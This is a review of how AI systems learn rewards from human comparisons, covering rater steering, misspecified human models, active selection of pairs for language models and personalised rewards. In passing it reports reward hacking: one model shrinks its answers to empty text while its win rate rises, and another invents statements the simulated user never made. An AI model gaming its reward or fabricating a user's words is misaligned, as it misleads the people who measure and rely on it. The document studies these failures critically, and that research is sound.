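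In the first experiment, 124 people played the delivery game, and the steered groups saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen. Showing these numbers requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only tests whether people can be influenced. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two numbers, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips without help. A follow-up gave other people the same training, then asked them about a spaceship game with different rewards.

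The last experiment in the table changed only the question, with nine people per group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on total reward, and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret.

The table shows the share of answers that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

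| Change | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than total reward did, which supports the earlier finding with new participants. Because untrained people already favoured regret, there was also less room to steer people towards it. In the spaceship game, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than people trained in total reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. The statistical tests treat every answer as independent, although each group in the last three experiments had only nine or ten people, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

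Steering people's answers toward a particular model usually produced better rewards when the program fitted that same model. The main exception was training people to judge total reward. Their answers fit the model better, but the learned rewards were still poor because the clips were mostly random and included too few useful early endings. Adding 50 synthetic answers about pairs with such endings improved the results considerably, so people had followed the rule but had been asked inadequate questions.

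Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, one question was meant to make people judge each clip by its outcome and what could follow. Instead, it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

One objection to these methods is that they change people's answers instead of learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people express their wishes. Their experiments can't settle this, because participants took their goals from the instructions. People trained to judge total reward rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those trained to judge regret, so some of them were apparently giving answers they didn't fully believe in.

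Still, no question is completely neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" lets each person choose a rule for comparing paths, and the program has to guess which one they used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train an AI system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. A question about immediate outcomes can be a fair way to learn someone's wishes if the program interprets the answers as being about immediate outcomes. But a passenger who answers it literally will prefer a clip that ends with the car driving at the wall to one in which it scrapes the wall, so the program can learn how bad a crash is only from clips that show one.

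### Errors that more answers don't remove

Suppose people judge the two car clips by regret, but the program treats their answers as judgments of total reward. If they choose B 98% of the time, the program estimates that B's total reward is 4 higher than A's, when it is really 1 lower. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.75 after 100 answers and about 0.08 after 10,000, so more answers make it more precise without correcting it. Similarly, a fit with a wrong Bradley-Terry formula settles on the closest match that formula allows.

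The same thing happens more gradually when the model is only slightly wrong. With six weights, the formula for linear rewards gives a typical random error of 0.49 after 100 answers and 0.12 after 1,600. If the wrong model adds an independent error of 0.3, the combined error is 0.57 after 100 answers and 0.32 after 1,600. After about 270 answers, the error from the wrong model is larger than the random error. Someone who has already given a few hundred answers may therefore gain more from a better model or a clearer question than from another thousand comparisons.

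How much a wrong model of the person matters in general is uncertain. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward, but their example requires behaviour that deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness assumption, the expected squared error in the reward's weights is at most proportional to the average difference between the assumed and actual behaviour. Improving the model lowers this bound, but collecting more demonstrations does not.

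*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the reward estimate far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes they saw both will conclude that they value the two about equally. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can push the estimate towards the opposite of the true reward. Comparisons largely avoid that error, because the program supplies both options.

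The total-reward model often works despite these problems. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people answer by regret, a flexible reward function fitted to totals learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so an agent that maximises this "reward" still behaves correctly. Small errors in the learned values can make it misbehave, for instance if a loop of actions has a positive total and the agent repeats it forever.

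But the best action depends on the environment. A learned reward that favours the left turn at a junction because the destination lies that way will be wrong if the destination moves. A linear reward with few features may fail even if the environment stays the same. If contact with the wall were the only feature that differed between the two car clips, the program would give wall contact a weight of +4 and teach the car to scrape the wall.

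Accuracy on held-out answers may not reveal the mistake, because a flexible function that has learned these shortfalls can predict new answers as well as the regret model does. It is safer to show people complete attempts that start from the same state, because the two models then agree, provided chance doesn't affect the outcomes. But these clips take longer to watch, and each answer gives less information about which step mattered.

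## Choosing comparisons for language models

People comparing text usually see two complete responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same point and finish the task, so judging by total reward and judging by regret give the same answer unless the conversation continues. The main difficulty is that training a chatbot can take tens or hundreds of thousands of labels (answers to comparisons, whether from people or machines). Several groups have tried to reduce this number by choosing the comparisons well, but their results from 2026 conflict. A paper from March reports needing a tenth of the labels, while one from April finds that choosing pairs at random works about as well as choosing them carefully.

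### One hundred estimates of the reward

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only a reward model and left the language model unchanged, so better training of the language model can't explain why they needed fewer comparisons. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a program picked two to compare. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, then checked how often that response beat an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

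The best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward estimates at random from a set of ten and compares the top response under each. It needed about 3,000 labels to perform as well as random pairs did with 30,000. Another method chose the pair on which the ten estimates disagreed most. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept asking about responses that earlier answers had shown to be poor.

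In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, along with the reward model. The language model generated 16 responses to each prompt, which made 120 possible pairs. The reward model converted each response into a list of numbers, and 100 small networks each turned that list into a reward.

Each small network adds together two parts. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the comparisons. Training makes the sum fit the answers, so the 100 networks come to agree about responses like those already compared. They still disagree about unfamiliar responses, because training has not yet offset their random parts. The program then picks the pair with the most disagreement:

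$$\max_{Y,Y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_{Z}\big[P(Y\succ Y'\mid X,Z)\big]$$

Here X is the prompt, Y and Y′ are two responses to it, and Z is the network's index, from 1 to 100. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea with three networks for their simulated robots.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

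### A measured tenfold saving

No person answered a comparison in this experiment. A simulator gave the labels, using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from real human feedback. It calculated the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair and drew an answer at random with that probability. The researchers compared four training methods:

| Method | Pairs compared | When the models learn |
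|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random, from the initial language model | After all the comparisons |
| Periodic | Random, from a recent version | From scratch after every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Random, from the current version | After every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Highest variance, from the current version | After every 64 comparisons |

The win rate is the average probability, measured on 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000.

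This tenfold saving combines several changes. Both online methods compare responses from a model that is already improving. They also train the language model on extra pairs that the reward model ranks without any new labels. And they add a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that raises or lowers the probability of a response:

$$\text{signal} = P(Y\succ Y'\mid X)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

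If Y has a 60% chance of winning, the signals for Y and Y′ are 0.1 and −0.1 without the nudge. With a nudge of ε = 0.01, they are 0.11 and −0.09. Online training without the nudge improved for a while and then collapsed.

The difference between the last two methods in the table is the effect of choosing which pairs to compare. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and the choice of pairs each brought large gains, but they report the tenfold saving only relative to offline training. How much of that saving comes from the choice of pairs is unknown.

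### A projected thousandfold saving

The paper also projects that 1 million labels with the new method would match 1 billion with offline training. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster. If the two methods reach the same win rate, the number of offline labels is proportional to the number of information-directed labels raised to the power b₁/b₂, where b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₂ to offline training.

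This power has to be about 2.2 if 20,000 labels match 200,000 and 1 million match 1 billion. If it were 1.5, 1 million labels would match about 70 million, and if it were 1, the saving would stay at tenfold. The projection is therefore very sensitive to the fitted slopes. It also extends to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but in the 2024 experiment every method's win rate levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity.

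### Choosing which prompts to ask about

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) saves labels by asking about only some prompts. Each network in a group picks the best of 20 responses to a prompt. The entropy of their votes is 0 if they all pick the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. The program sends high-entropy prompts to an "oracle", here another reward model, and labels pairs for the remaining prompts itself.

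The researchers compared AERO with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With the same number of oracle labels, up to 30,000, AERO had a clearly higher win rate on models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline was also online, so online training alone can't explain the gain. But AERO's language model also trained on pairs that the program itself had labelled, so part of the gain may come from this extra data. AERO's lead over an earlier active method was smaller.

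Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, chose prompts for which a reward model predicted clear differences between responses. Training on a tenth of the public data set UltraFeedback, selected this way, gave a win rate of 37.0% on a standard benchmark, against a peak of 36.5% for the whole set. The researchers didn't compare this with a random tenth, so the result may only mean that most of the data was unnecessary. Training on half the prompts, selected the same way, beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on the benchmark's length-adjusted win rate.

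### Pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of choosing pairs of responses to compare. Thirty language models answered each prompt, the method being tested selected two of the responses, and another language model judged them on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a language model with 8 billion parameters and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each model improved on its benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

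| How the program chose pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. Double Thompson sampling, the best method in the 2024 experiment, did worse than random choice on both measures. It tends to pair two good responses, and the language model learns little from the small difference between them. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which the paper introduces, try to pair a good response with a much worse one.

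With these two methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. This figure is more relevant to someone who wants a reward function that reflects preferences. Both methods reduced the number of labels needed but required more computation, because thirty models had to answer every prompt.

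The method in the last row of the table raises doubts about what the language-model benchmarks measure. It always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better. Nobody judged any pairs, yet this method had the highest language-model score, mostly because of one benchmark. A model can evidently improve a lot on these benchmarks by learning to tell generally good responses from generally bad ones. DRTS and DeltaUCB also favour pairs for which it is easy to predict which response a person will choose, and such choices reveal little about how one person's taste differs from other people's.

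### A guarantee that depends on the margins

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different goal, which is to learn a reward that orders every pair in a fixed pool correctly. They assume a linear reward with known features and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a pair with feature difference z and true weights θ*, the margin is z · θ*. The difficulty of the whole pool is

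$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z\cdot\theta^*)^2}$$

where λ is the share of questions spent on each pair, and H(λ) measures how much those answers would reveal about the weights. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair's margin, so a pair is difficult if the questions cover it poorly or if its two responses are nearly tied.

Zhao and Jun prove that their method needs a number of labels proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and the labels used in a warm-up phase. They also prove that no equally reliable method can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest margin. The method has to repeat all the questions from its main phase at the end, because the proof requires that the questions in the final data don't depend on the answers in that data.

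A simpler version asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|$$

where D(z) is the margin of error and θ̂ · z is the estimated reward difference. If the estimate is 3 ± 2, the order is already clear, and the score is −1. If the estimate is 0.1 ± 0.5, the score is 0.4, so the program asks about this pair even though it has the smaller margin of error.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, each depending on a different weight. Ninety-nine have a margin of 1, and one has a margin of 0.1. The number of answers a pair needs grows with one over the margin squared, so if each easy pair needs one unit of answers, the near-tie needs about 100. A program that always asks about the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the near-tie needs, for a total of about 10,000 units. The simpler version of Zhao and Jun's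 method stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs about 199 units. But with the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, a unit is roughly 800 to 1,000 answers, so the guarantee still requires about 170,000 answers. It is useful for comparing strategies, but it doesn't ensure success with a few hundred answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler version on Anthropic's public data set of human-labelled comparisons. They kept a small Gemma model fixed and learned only a linear reward from its internal representation. Averaged over 50 runs, the method's held-out accuracy was higher than that of random choice or four other methods. The learned rewards were also better at picking the best of eight responses, though some of these differences could be due to chance. This is good evidence that choosing pairs, rather than drawing them at random, can help a reward model learn from human labels.

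The result may not carry over to a reward model whose internal representation also changes. Liu and colleagues caution that many methods of this kind rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied its quality for deep networks. Zhao and Jun also leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) does analyse a language model that learns while it collects comparisons, and gives a bound on its regret that also adapts to the difficulty of the task.

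### Random choice in online training

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with one active strategy while training language models of 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters online with DPO. They took prompts from Anthropic's data set and UltraFeedback, with 10,000 pairs for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 provided the labels and scored the results.

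The active strategy first chooses the prompts for which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning they vary the most. It then picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO calculates from how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each response.

The researchers tested 27 combinations of model, judge and goal, with three runs for each method. Random choice of pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, and active choice in the other 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version after training on random pairs, and 49.0% after training on actively chosen pairs. Active choice also increased the time for each round of questions and training from 9 seconds to 181.

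Actively choosing pairs sometimes prevented a model from collapsing. When a small Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs but didn't fall with actively chosen ones. However, some models trained on actively chosen pairs from UltraFeedback collapsed too.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, other data sets and other strategies might give different results. The choice of strategy is probably the most important of these limits. A language model can have many possible responses to a prompt even when the program can already predict which of them people prefer. The model's entropy therefore doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward, which the 100 networks in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* estimate.

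### What could explain the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared active choice with random pairs from a model that was learning online. Asghari and colleagues compared their full method with offline training, so their tenfold saving includes gains from online learning that Oh and colleagues' baseline already had.

The benefit of choosing comparisons carefully also depends on the pool of responses. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of 30 models of very different quality, so careful selection could find pairs with much larger differences than random selection would. Oh and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from one model, which leaves less to gain from careful selection. Asghari and colleagues also used responses from one model but still found a benefit, perhaps because they had a better measure of uncertainty.

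Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already contain so much knowledge that comparisons mainly adjust their style, and random pairs are enough for that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 9-billion-parameter model that benefited from chosen pairs was larger than any of theirs.

A win rate can rise while the responses get worse. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a Gemma model gave shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. Asghari and colleagues measured success with the same simulator that gave the labels, so their win rates measure improvement by the simulator's criteria. People might not agree that the responses improved that much.

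The results are compatible if choosing pairs helps only when the responses differ enough and the program estimates its own uncertainty well. Testing this would require running both strategies with the same model, judge and online baseline.

### Labels from a simulated crowd

Most of these labels came from programs, but tests with human labels also had mixed results. Zhao and Jun found that choosing comparisons helped for text. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested simulated control tasks with crowd-sourced human labels, and none of its methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones.

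The simulators also represent many people at once. The one used in 2024 gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, the rate expected if 75% of people preferred one response and 25% the other. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that one person would be more consistent, so they treat the simulator as a pool of raters. A reward learned from its answers describes the pool's preferences and would poorly serve a user who usually sides with the minority.

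These experiments also used far more labels than one user could provide. At one minute per comparison, 20,000 labels would take 333 hours. A user who answered 300 questions would fill fewer than five of Asghari and colleagues' 64-question batches. A method for that user would therefore probably have to start from a reward model already trained on other people's data.

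## Fitting a language model to one user from a few comparisons

A user's answers to a dozen questions may show which known tastes are closest to theirs, but they can't teach a program what good writing is. Most methods for personalising language models therefore learn a small set of reward functions from many people's comparisons and use the new user's answers only to decide how to mix those functions.

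### Three shared functions and one user

For user u, prompt x and response y, the reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The K functions φₖ are the same for every user, and the weight w_{u,k} measures how much user u cares about the k-th one. This is the linear reward from the driving studies, except that a program learns the features from data rather than using a designer's list.

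Suppose there are three shared functions that measure brevity, warmth and detail. Response A scores 2 higher than response B on brevity and 1 lower on each of the others. For a user with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the reward difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a 69% chance that the user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the difference is −0.7 and the chance is 33%. A single reward fitted to both users' answers would predict about 51%, which doesn't reflect either user's preference.

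The program first uses comparisons from many people to fit the shared functions and each person's weights together. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only that user's weights. With three weights and ten answers, the formula for linear rewards gives a typical error of about 1.1 in the predicted reward difference. An error that large can turn a 50% prediction into 75%, but fitting thousands of weights as precisely would take thousands of answers.

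### LoRe and PReF

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pretrained reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. Its shared reward functions are weighted sums of those numbers, and each user's reward is a weighted average of the shared functions, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. This constraint leaves little room for overfitting to a few answers, but it also limits what a user can express. If every shared function scores response A above response B, the user's learned reward will too, however many answers the user gives.

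One test of LoRe used PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. LoRe learned the shared functions from 643 people, then was fitted to each of 643 others using about four comparisons per person. It predicted 71.0% of the new users' remaining choices, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function used for everyone.

Two later groups ran LoRe on PRISM and found no gain over a shared reward. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used almost the same number of people as the original test and measured 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for a shared reward. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, used a smaller language model and got 59.7% for LoRe and 60.2% for a shared reward. In both groups' tests on summaries of Reddit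 posts, where each new user gave 50 comparisons, LoRe beat a shared reward by 0.6 to 2 percentage points. Four comparisons may be too few for this method, and the original ten-point gain on PRISM looks doubtful.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, PReF, which allows negative weights but penalises large ones. After each answer, PReF calculates which combination of weights is still most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ along that combination for the user to compare. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

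The shared functions in PReF need not match any quality a person could name. Doubling one function and halving everyone's weight for it changes no prediction, and neither does blending the functions if the weights change to compensate. The researchers showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and asked it to describe the function. Its descriptions included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which were close to the traits the researchers had built into the data.

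Those data came from 84 simulated users. A language model played each user, with two traits from a list of seven opposing pairs, such as long or short answers. Shenfeld and colleagues then tried the resulting functions on 28 human volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses without knowing that the first 15 were for learning their weights and the last 15 for testing them. In the test pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

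This is direct evidence, rare in studies of personalised rewards, that people liked what the learned reward produced. It is weaker evidence that the reward captured individual tastes. If most volunteers liked, say, more elaborate answers than GPT-4o gives by default, one adaptation for everybody might have won about as often. Showing volunteers some responses adapted to another person's weights would have tested whether fitting the reward to each person mattered.

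Users can also describe their tastes in words. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how a model should behave, and responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. But a language model played the participants, both making the comparisons and judging the responses, so these results don't show that real people express their tastes better by comparing responses than by writing instructions.

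### Results for new users in 2026

Cai and colleagues' method, meta reward modelling, changes the starting point for a new user's weights. As in the earlier work on robots with several related tasks, the program searches for starting weights that give a good reward after one small correction. During training, it also puts more emphasis on users whose choices it predicts badly.

Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation, represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single point. The distribution is wide when the user has given few answers. The program also becomes less confident when the shared functions disagree about a pair. If μ is the predicted reward difference and s² is the variance of the shared functions' differences, weighted by the user's weights, the chance of preferring A is

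$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. For the first user in the example, μ is 0.8 and s² is 2.16, so the prediction falls from 69% to 64%. On PRISM, this kind of caution cut the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also trains on responses that nobody has judged. The program first learns from the user's comparisons, then predicts whether the user would like each unjudged response and trains on the predictions it is confident about. This requires scores that mean the same thing for different prompts, which comparisons don't provide. If the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0, both orders may be right, but no single threshold separates liked from disliked responses. PerSPL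 therefore pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which moves both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

The table shows the accuracy of these methods on new users' choices. The shared reward is one Bradley-Terry model trained on everybody's comparisons.

| Method | Users and data | Comparisons from each new user | Shared reward | Personal reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reward modelling | Real, PRISM | From about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
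| Meta reward modelling | Real, Reddit summaries | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
| Variational factorisation | Real, PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| Variational factorisation | Real, Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
| PerSPL | Real, Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 2.9 |
| PerSPL | Real, Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| Variational factorisation | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
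| PerSPL | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% | 6.5 |
| PerSPL | Simulated, HelpSteer2 | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% | 8.0 |

Meta reward modelling reached 65.2% and 69.6% on the two real data sets with a newer pretrained reward model. The table gives its results with the older model because the shared reward used that one.

PerSPL's larger gains are partly due to a weak baseline. Its shared reward scored 64.3% on the Reddit summaries, while Cai and colleagues' scored 67.8% with the same numbers of users and comparisons. Against that higher score, PerSPL's gain shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.3. On HelpSteer2, the pretrained reward model scored 67.4% without further training, better than the shared reward that Xu and colleagues trained. The unjudged responses also contributed little for new users. Removing both these responses and the adjustment to the average scores lowered accuracy by only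 0.1 to 0.7 points in the four settings where the researchers tried it.

The Chatbot Arena result covers only 38 people, half of them new users. All 38 came from a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The whole test set has 571 comparisons, so a gain of 2.9 points for the new users amounts to roughly eight comparisons.

### A judge that reads the user's choices

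In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of a weighted sum. They train it to read a user's earlier choices, write a description of that user, list weighted scoring criteria, and score new responses by those criteria. They tested it on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM data on users whose choices are hard to predict and seem to call for personalisation.

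On the Chatbot Arena part, with 131 users, accuracy depended strongly on the first few comparisons:

| Comparisons from the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

With one or two comparisons, the personalised judge did worse than a shared reward that ignores the user, which scored 67.2%. One choice can have many explanations, and a judge that infers the wrong one will apply it to the user's other choices. With three comparisons, the judge was 5.5 points better than the shared reward on Chatbot Arena and 2 points better on PRISM. The test stopped at four comparisons, so it doesn't show whether dozens would help.

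Zhang and colleagues improved the results further by having the judge write 16 sets of criteria for the user and averaging the resulting scores with those from eight similar users. This gave 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. The similar users' scores helped reduce noise but couldn't replace the user's own answers, since on their own they gave only 66.9% and 57.7%.

### Simulated users who fit the method

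The gains in the table are generally larger for simulated users, partly because each simulated user's reward is exactly a mixture of a few shared functions, as the methods assume. A real person's taste may not have this form. In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores. In HelpSteer2, people rated responses on five qualities, and each simulated user weights those ratings differently.

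PersonalLLM also makes the choices unusually clear. Each comparison pairs the highest-scoring of eight responses with the lowest-scoring one, and the simulated user always picks the higher-scoring response. Accuracy of 95% on such pairs shows that a program can recover mixing weights from nine answers when there is nothing else to learn.

On real data, the methods describe people very simply. Meta reward modelling uses two shared functions, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement. PerSPL also uses two for the Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena. Because its weights add up to 1, a single number describes each user by placing them on a line between two standard rewards. A dozen noisy answers may not support a more detailed description, but this one leaves out much of what someone wants in a piece of writing.

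### Asking new users about their preferences

A program can also ask about preferences directly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which asks a new user to rate criteria such as a conversational tone on a scale from 1 to 5. Before asking, it learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If the new user gives a conversational tone a 1, CAPE raises its estimate that this person wants formal definitions and may ask about those next.

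The program always asks the question with the highest information gain about the user's whole profile. With 15 criteria, it can calculate this gain exactly for every remaining question. After five questions, it predicts the user's answers on the other ten criteria and passes the whole profile to a language model, which writes the response.

The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, scoring responses on a scale from 0 for a generic response to 100 for one written with the user's complete profile. CAPE scored 77 to 87. A program that asked no questions and assumed average preferences scored 72 to 82, so CAPE's five questions added only about 4 to 6 points. In most cases, knowing what people generally want from this kind of task raised the score far more than the individual's answers did.

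In CAPE, five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Choosing the questions well made a much larger difference in PReF, which needed 15 instead of more than 40. This disparity is plausible because a random question in CAPE already isolates one criterion, while two random responses to a prompt may hardly differ in the respects that are still uncertain.

All of CAPE's users were simulated, which caused a problem for one of the comparison methods, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions. When the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on each answer, the model learned to make up things the user had said earlier, and the simulator accepted them. The researchers therefore used simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing. These simulations also leave out the possibility that real people may contradict themselves or change their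 minds.

### What 70% accuracy means

When accuracy is near 70%, part of the error may come from the users. If someone picks the response they really prefer only 70% of the time on a typical pair, even a perfect reward can't predict more than 70% of their answers. They would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, so asking users some questions twice would show how close the learned rewards are to this limit.

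The more serious problem is that most of the accuracy doesn't come from fitting the individual. On PRISM, a shared reward predicts 64 of 100 choices in Cai and colleagues' test, and the personalised one predicts about 65. That is a net gain, so the personalised reward might correct one prediction and spoil none, or correct ten and spoil nine. A better measure of personalisation would be accuracy on the choices where the user disagrees with the shared reward, together with the number of the shared reward's correct predictions that the personalised one gets wrong.

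Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure what happens when a language model optimises the reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only predictions, and warn that a reward learned from one person's narrow feedback may be especially easy to exploit. Some other groups used their rewards to produce responses. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write eight responses to each prompt and used the learned reward to select one. GPT-5.1, given the user's profile, then judged the responses selected by the personalised reward to be better than those selected by competing methods. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their judge's scores, which raised the model's average rating for personalised quality from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5.

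These ratings also came from language models. A model can check whether a response fits a written profile, but the profile may leave out what made a user prefer one response to another. PReF's 28 volunteers are the only people in these studies who judged responses made for them.

### Users unlike the training population

Shared functions can express only tastes that some of the training users had, or combinations of those tastes. PReF's functions came from simulated users who differed in seven traits. If a volunteer cared mainly about some other quality, the program could not learn this, however many questions they answered. In a harder version of HelpSteer2, PerSPL's accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0% when each new user gave 50 answers instead of 10. A shortage of answers does not seem to explain most of the remaining errors there, which may come from the shared functions themselves.

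For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only 38% of choices correctly, which is below chance. Luck alone could produce a figure this low, so it doesn't show that the method gets some people's tastes backwards. If every user had nine test comparisons, the average in Lee and colleagues' version of the data, and the model had the same 65% chance of being right on each one, the unluckiest tenth of users would have an average accuracy of 37%. The extra attention to difficult users raised the figure for the worst tenth by only 0.7 points.

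Zhang and colleagues checked small groups instead of individuals. They sorted the PRISM users' preferences into 50 groups, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across them. The average over groups was almost the same as the average over all comparisons, so small groups did not do worse overall. But the judge's own descriptions of users determined the groups. If a description got someone's taste wrong, that person could end up in a large group of people with whom they had little in common, and the check would not reveal the mistake.

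These results don't show whether unusual users are badly served. Finding out would take many more test comparisons per person. The Reddit data has well over a thousand comparisons for each annotator, but it covers only 40 annotators, all of whom judged summaries.

### One person, several topics

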